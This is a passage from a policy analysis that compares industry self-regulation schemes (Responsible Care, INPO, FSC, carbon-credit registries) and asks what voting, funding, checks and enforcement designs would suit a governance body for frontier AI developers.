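A badge that anyone can get is most useful to a company with something to hide, because it makes the company look like its cleaner competitors. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses it along with moral hazard, where members may make less effort once they have the badge, and free riding, where other firms can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work.

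Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that the program slowed improvement.

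The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a large fall among members does not by itself show that Responsible Care worked. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have reduced the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of this reduction is due to the programme.

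Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, dealt with adverse selection differently. In their example, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because it has to do that work anyway, joining Responsible Care costs it less. Joining also makes its Louisiana plant a member, although the New Jersey pressure doesn't directly affect pollution there. Any change at the Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to be due to the programme. Using this approach and others, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to the size of a plant's workforce.

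The table compares this result with those of four other studies.

| Study | Plants | Period | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Membership and toxic emissions | Slower improvement, not significant in the stricter test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 | 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution per employee | No reduction; toxic air pollution 7–9% higher in some tests |
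| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | Fewer accidents |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Outside certification and emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Outside certification and accidents | No significant effect |

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final estimate, published in 2013, was worse for the programme, with members' plants emitting 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Shared safety advice may therefore work without penalties where a pollution code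 does not.

From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents. Neither study found that certification made a clear difference.

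These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that outside checks alone would not fix the programme. The likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices rather than emissions, and a factory could have an excellent system for pursuing a modest target.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at protecting the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. Outsiders may have learned to tell careful companies from careless ones, but the pollution studies suggest that membership may instead have reassured people more than members' behaviour justified.

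### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Reactor operators fund and control it, and campaigners have no vote. Even so, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes the industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, in which safety improved at the worst plants and across the industry as a whole.

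INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. This is a second-party check, since the inspectors' employers face inspections too. But the inspectors know how a control room should run, and they have good reason to care about badly run plants elsewhere, because another meltdown could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO grades the plants, and utilities' chief executives see how their own plants compare.

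The utilities also face financial pressure. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so each helps to pay for damage at the others' plants. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut down a plant, backs both. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, INPO also got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care faced no similar threat from its trade association.

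INPO is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that an industry-founded body is bound to be captured. It is harder to say how much of the safety improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox add that INPO dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care, and that regulation limited competition among utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival.

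INPO keeps its plant grades confidential and does not consult the public on its standards, so it would score poorly on much of van der Ven's index. Its record suggests an organisation can improve safety without the openness that ecolabels need. Shoppers have to rely on what a label's owner publishes, whereas the NRC can inspect a reactor itself.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these they develop five recommendations for industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary bodies can use companies' expertise to address new risks. But they chose two industries where such bodies had helped to improve safety, so it is hard to tell which features caused the success and which were also present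 in failed programmes. RAND, an American research organisation, looked for lessons on AI security in seven more varied regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. It warns that competition raises doubts about self-regulation, and that overly strict security rules could keep small firms out.

### Founders, votes and money

The strength of a standard-setter's rules is fairly consistently linked to who founded it. Independent sponsors had stricter rules in Darnall and colleagues' survey, NGO-founded organisations followed more good practice in van der Ven's, and FSC's American standard grew stricter faster than that of its industry-backed rival. Consumers also tend to trust labels from environmental groups more than those from business associations. The link between founders and results is much weaker. Gold Standard's main stove methodology was more accurate than the UN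 one that Verra accepted, but it still produced far too many credits. Responsible Care and INPO were both founded by industry, yet their records are very different.

There is less evidence on voting. Bennett counted which organisations gave producers votes but did not test whether this made their standards work better, and van der Ven's index does not isolate the effect of votes. The forest cases show how votes shape rules, since FSC's business and environmental members can each block a change, while PEFC's owners can pass one without campaigners' consent. Equal votes may also help FSC keep the trust of the environmental groups that remain members, but it is unknown whether equal votes produce better forests. Rules on closing logging roads probably protect elephants in Central Africa, and they would work just as well if a government or a company had written them.

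The source of funding does not distinguish the successes from the failures. INPO and Responsible Care both relied on their industries for money, as the forest and carbon bodies largely do. Van der Ven's finding about industry money covers only initial funding, so it does not show whether annual fees or charges per credit make a body more lenient. The lower scores for expertise and auditing are a warning sign, but they measure procedure, not results. Non-profit organisations scored higher on the index than for-profit ones, though non-profit status mattered only about half as much as having NGO founders.

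### Checks, sanctions and outside pressure

Independent ecolabels require outside checks more often than industry labels do. However, the studies of Responsible Care found no clear improvement in safety or pollution after certification became compulsory, and auditors approved most of the carbon credits that later failed researchers' tests. Checks seem to help more when the assessor measures something close to the result. Gold Standard's methodology for metered stoves was far more accurate than methodologies that relied on a short survey, though the evidence for it is thin. At INPO, the inspectors' knowledge and access may have mattered more than their independence.

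The argument for sanctions rests mainly on the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care. King and Lenox hypothesized that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. The forest and carbon cases are consistent with this but don't prove it. FSC has been slow to expel large companies, and Verra has sometimes struggled to recover credits it should not have issued. Nobody has compared two otherwise similar schemes, one with strong penalties and one without.

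Outside pressure is the most common feature of the successful cases. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that effective programmes use pressure from NGOs or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also tend to have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The NRC backed INPO, and FSC expelled Schweighofer only after protests. After 1990, chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' attention to non-members.

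Outside pressure can fade, though. Jennifer Nash found that the environmental codes of American trade associations arose in industries that the public and government distrusted or saw as unsafe. Responsible Care began under intense pressure of this kind. If the programme then calmed the public, as Barnett and King's results might suggest, it also weakened members' reasons to keep improving. A regulator with its own inspectors is less likely to lose interest than the public. The evidence here concerns conduct and results more than the strictness of written rules, but it comes mostly from case histories, and pressure is harder to measure than votes.

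### Other explanations

The biggest difficulty is the small number of cases. If a scheme could either have or lack each of the six features, there would be 64 combinations, and FSC, PEFC, Gold Standard, Verra, Responsible Care and INPO cover six at most. The features also tend to occur together. Founders who want strict rules tend to choose both balanced votes and outside auditors, so their determination might explain what looks like an effect of the voting system.

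Schemes also cover different activities. Verra, for example, credits forest protection, but Gold Standard does not. Average scores in van der Ven's survey ranged from 0.34 for cosmetics labels to 0.76 for labels on commodities such as sugar, so a badly designed label in one sector could outscore a relatively good one in another.

Because firms choose which schemes to join, a scheme can look better or worse than it is. A pollution programme might cut its members' emissions by a fifth, from 200 tonnes each to 160, while non-members stay at 100. Someone who compared the two groups only afterwards would find that members polluted 60% more and might wrongly call the programme a failure. The opposite happens when a label attracts firms that were already careful, as may be true of some FSC-certified forests. Measuring change over time only partly solves this, because dirty firms often have cheaper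 ways to improve.

Rival schemes also copy one another. If an industry-backed label adopts half of its NGO-backed rival's new rules, a comparison of the two will show only half of the difference the NGO founders made. The stricter scheme can also hold back for fear of losing members, which would narrow the gap further. Van der Ven compared labels at a single point in time, so the study could not detect either process. Its finding that competition had no clear effect may be the result of two effects cancelling out.

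## Whether these designs would work for frontier AI

There are too few standard-setters to show statistically which voting system works best, but we can still work out what would happen to a particular proposal under each system.

### One rule, three voting systems

Suppose a new AI standards body includes six developers and six civil-society members. A proposed rule would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. All six developers oppose the rule, and five of the six civil-society members support it.

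The table compares a company-only board like the Frontier Model Forum's, a board with FINRA's mix of governors, and three equal chambers with FSC's thresholds, one each for developers, public-interest groups and independent researchers. It assumes that everyone votes, that both boards decide by simple majority, and that the researchers and the public governors split five to one, like the civil-society members. The FINRA-style board has 23 votes, including the chief executive's.

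| System | Votes for the rule | Result | Who can pass a rule | Who can block a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-only board | 0 of 6 | Fails | Any four companies | Any three companies |
| FINRA-style board | 10 of 23, or 11 with the chief executive | Fails | The 12 public governors, or the 10 industry governors with two others | The industry governors with two others |
| Three equal chambers | 56% overall, but none of the developers | Fails | A majority in every chamber and two thirds overall | Half of any chamber, so three developers are enough |

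If all 12 public governors had backed the rule, it would have passed however the rest of the board voted. The FINRA-style board is the only one of the three that could impose a rule every developer opposed, but its public majority is so narrow that almost all the public governors would have to agree. With equal chambers, at least four of the six developers would have to agree, the same number as on a company-only board.

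Equal chambers do better at protecting an existing rule. If the testing rule were in force and the developers wanted to repeal it, a company-only board would do so by six votes to none. On the FINRA-style board, the ten industry governors and the two public governors who disliked the rule would have 12 votes, enough to repeal it. Equal chambers would keep it, because most researchers and public-interest groups would vote against repeal. FSC's chambers had strict principles to defend from the start, but a new AI body with no rules would not, so its vetoes would mainly help the developers.

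FINRA now wants to give up its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. On a board of ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, the industry governors could block any rule on their own. The public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement action, after the SEC found that traders on the Nasdaq market had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that its predecessor removed that conflict when it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight remains. The request suggests that a public majority at an AI body might not last unless the law required it.

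### The design proposals

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a body that every frontier developer would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company could easily push through a rule that suited only itself. Three months earlier, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) had given each company its own seat.

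New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants outsiders whom the industry respects, but this requirement would let the industry governors reject any candidate known to favour the testing rule.

If a board refused to act, a government supervisor could ask it for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the board's response was inadequate. Developers would then have a reason to accept a rule they had helped to draft. But Thomas acknowledges that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so any supervisor would be under political control. A president who wanted faster AI development could appoint a supervisor who never asked for the testing rule.

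Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy focus more on money and access in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They want no AI company to fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations. Public-interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats, but the three do not rely on seats alone, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

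They also want developers to commit to both funding and model access in a single multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The agreement would cover models that a company uses only internally. The case for guaranteed access is stronger than the case against industry money. Reactor operators paid for INPO, and it still seems to have improved safety, but inspectors cannot do their job without access to the plant.

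Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to a proposal that AI executives made at the G7 summit in June. It calls for governments and civil society to join the companies in setting standards, and argues that voluntary compliance would reduce a standard to a suggestion. Its models are the Financial Action Task Force, which punishes countries with weak controls on money laundering by blacklisting them, and the Basel rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. These are good examples of enforcement but not of giving outsiders a vote, since public authorities run both systems.

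Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes several competing private bodies instead of one:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one, which certifies it and audits it every year.
3. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model cannot sue the developer for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
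4. If a private body is negligent, the commission can take away its licence, and every developer it certified loses that protection.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If one developer's poorly supervised model caused a disaster, a careful developer under the same body would lose protection too. Thomas objects that members of a small body would put little pressure on each other. If one body covered all six developers, the commission might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

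An article from the Cato Institute argues against modelling an AI body on FINRA. American stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but Congress gave the SEC much more control over them in 1975, and the article predicts that government control over an AI body would grow in the same way. The US Constitution also limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private organisation. The more power an AI body had to block a model's release, the more government review it would need, and the slower it would become.

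Cato instead proposes specialised bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write and run tests, but an agency would either decide whether to suspend a model or review the decision before it took effect. Cato acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient body, as timber firms can with rival labels, and proposes a federal minimum standard to limit this.

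### How AI differs from timber

Six developers could coordinate far more easily than the 400 or so organisations in FSC's economic chamber. In a three-chamber system, each developer would hold about 5.6% of the total vote, roughly 90 times the share of a northern company in FSC. This strengthens the case for giving outsiders votes. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members and also concludes that it would need strong independent directors, but adds that regulators can watch a dozen firms more closely than thousands.

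Having so few developers also makes direct government testing more practical. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private system. If a government did the testing well, it would matter less who voted in a private body.

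FSC's environmental members have power over timber companies because the companies want FSC's label. Frontier AI has no equivalent certified product, so a developer that lost a vote on a testing rule could release its model anyway without losing a label its customers look for. Outside votes would matter only if something else made the rules binding.

Secrecy would limit both what members can vote on and what outsiders can check. Nguyen and colleagues expect that evaluators will sometimes discover capabilities that are themselves national security secrets, and that the body will become a target for spies. A large membership could not see such findings, so it could not sensibly vote on whether a particular model should go ahead. It could still vote on general rules, such as how long testing must last. Groups such as Earthsight can investigate timber companies from outside, but they could not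 inspect a secret test result. This strengthens the case for giving a few outsiders security clearance and a seat on the board. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer and classifying the most dangerous details.

Rapid change weakens the case for outside votes on technical details. An assembly that meets every three years, like FSC's, could not keep a hacking test up to date. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could let its technical staff update the tests the same way and leave the main principles to a vote.

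Antitrust law slightly strengthens the case for giving outsiders a say in the rules, because a rule they helped to pass looks less like a deal between competitors. Such a rule would still need legal protection. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House accord as something like a soft antitrust waiver, since it approves of regular meetings on safety standards. But the administration could threaten enforcement against companies that coordinated to slow AI development.

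Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to involve outsiders before a release. FSC can withdraw a certificate while most of the forest is still standing, and Verra can ask for replacement credits. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. The people who might suffer from a dangerous release also have no say on a board made up only of companies.

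To prevent such a release, a body would need the power to block it as well as votes on rules. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the government must test models before release but cannot block them, and a developer can release a model if the tests are not finished by a deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore let a model through by default. If a model had to wait for a decision instead, developers would have a reason to help the evaluator finish on time.

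### What could replace timber buyers?

Governments could encourage developers to meet standards by buying only from those that do. Thomas suggests that the US government could do this with standards approved by its AI testing centre, even before Congress passes a law. This would work only if the contracts were worth more to a developer than what it would gain by ignoring the standards. A developer with $300 million in federal contracts would rather lose them than lose $1 billion in sales by waiting for a test. The government might also make exceptions for a model it badly wanted.

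Private customers could help as well. Ball expects developers to depend on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and thinks certification may matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. A bank might insist on certification to satisfy its regulator. But the bank mainly cares whether a model is safe for the bank, and might care less whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

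Insurers can require safety measures. The nuclear operators' insurer requires membership of INPO, and cyber insurers have recently reduced some risks by requiring basic measures such as prompt software updates. Insurance could therefore eliminate the worst practices at AI companies, but it is unlikely to identify the best ones. It is also less suited to the largest risks. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner may carry $750 million to $2 billion of cover. The US government provides a further layer of cover for nuclear accidents.

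Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and they are filed only after the harm. Ball argues that judges and juries without technical expertise would set unpredictable standards, and compares suing a developer over a user's crime to suing a telephone company over a fraudster's calls. The comparison is weaker if the developer knew its model could give unusual help with a crime and released it without safeguards.

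Ball's plan still depends on liability, because protection from lawsuits attracts only companies that expect to be sued. The Institute for Security and Technology would instead offer no blanket protection and use liability for severe harms as the backstop for other rules. A compromise is possible, since Ball would accept protection that ended above a damage threshold, such as $500 million. Developers would then have a reason to join a private body but would remain liable for the worst disasters.

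A law could press companies to comply more directly than buyers do for FSC, by making compliance a condition of releasing a model. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in how Britain deals with AI, including independent verification of safety claims, the power to stop a model, and stronger safeguards for releases that developers cannot reverse. A compulsory rule would depend on a government's willingness to enforce it rather than on whether customers cared about it.

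### Objections to outside votes

Civil-society members may know less than developers about how a model works, but members of the forest bodies did not need to do all the technical work. FSC's members vote on motions, and certifiers do the audits. Thomas proposes a similar division for AI, in which technical staff would draft the rules and governors would approve them and settle disputes. NGOs can also acquire expertise, as the Brazilian groups did when they helped write a forest methodology for Verra. Their involvement did not guarantee accuracy, since Verra later replaced its older forest methodologies.

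Companies might also win over the outsiders. *FINRA Governance Review*, published by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, questioned the independence of several of FINRA's public governors. It found that many had come from long careers in the securities industry, and a critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest* called the result "a de facto industry board". PIABA is not neutral, since its members often oppose brokers in disputes, but the voting example shows how much two sympathetic public governors could matter.

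FSC's chambers offer some protection because a company would have to persuade dozens of organisations instead of two people. In 2022, for example, the environmental and social chambers rejected expulsion rules that most business members wanted. That protection would be weaker in AI if only a few groups took part and relied on developers for money. Brookings, which argues for civil-society involvement, discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. An AI body could require members to publish their funding sources, and could bar groups that depend on developers from the public-interest chamber.

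The forest record gives the most support to the objection about deadlock. FSC's business members held up wood tracking for three years, and the assembly then agreed only on a roadmap. FSC still passed other motions, but AI could change a great deal during a three-year dispute. One remedy is Thomas's plan for a supervisor that can set the body a deadline and write the rule itself if the response is inadequate. Another is to put a minimum testing rule into law before the body's first vote, so that models must still be tested while members argue about improving it.
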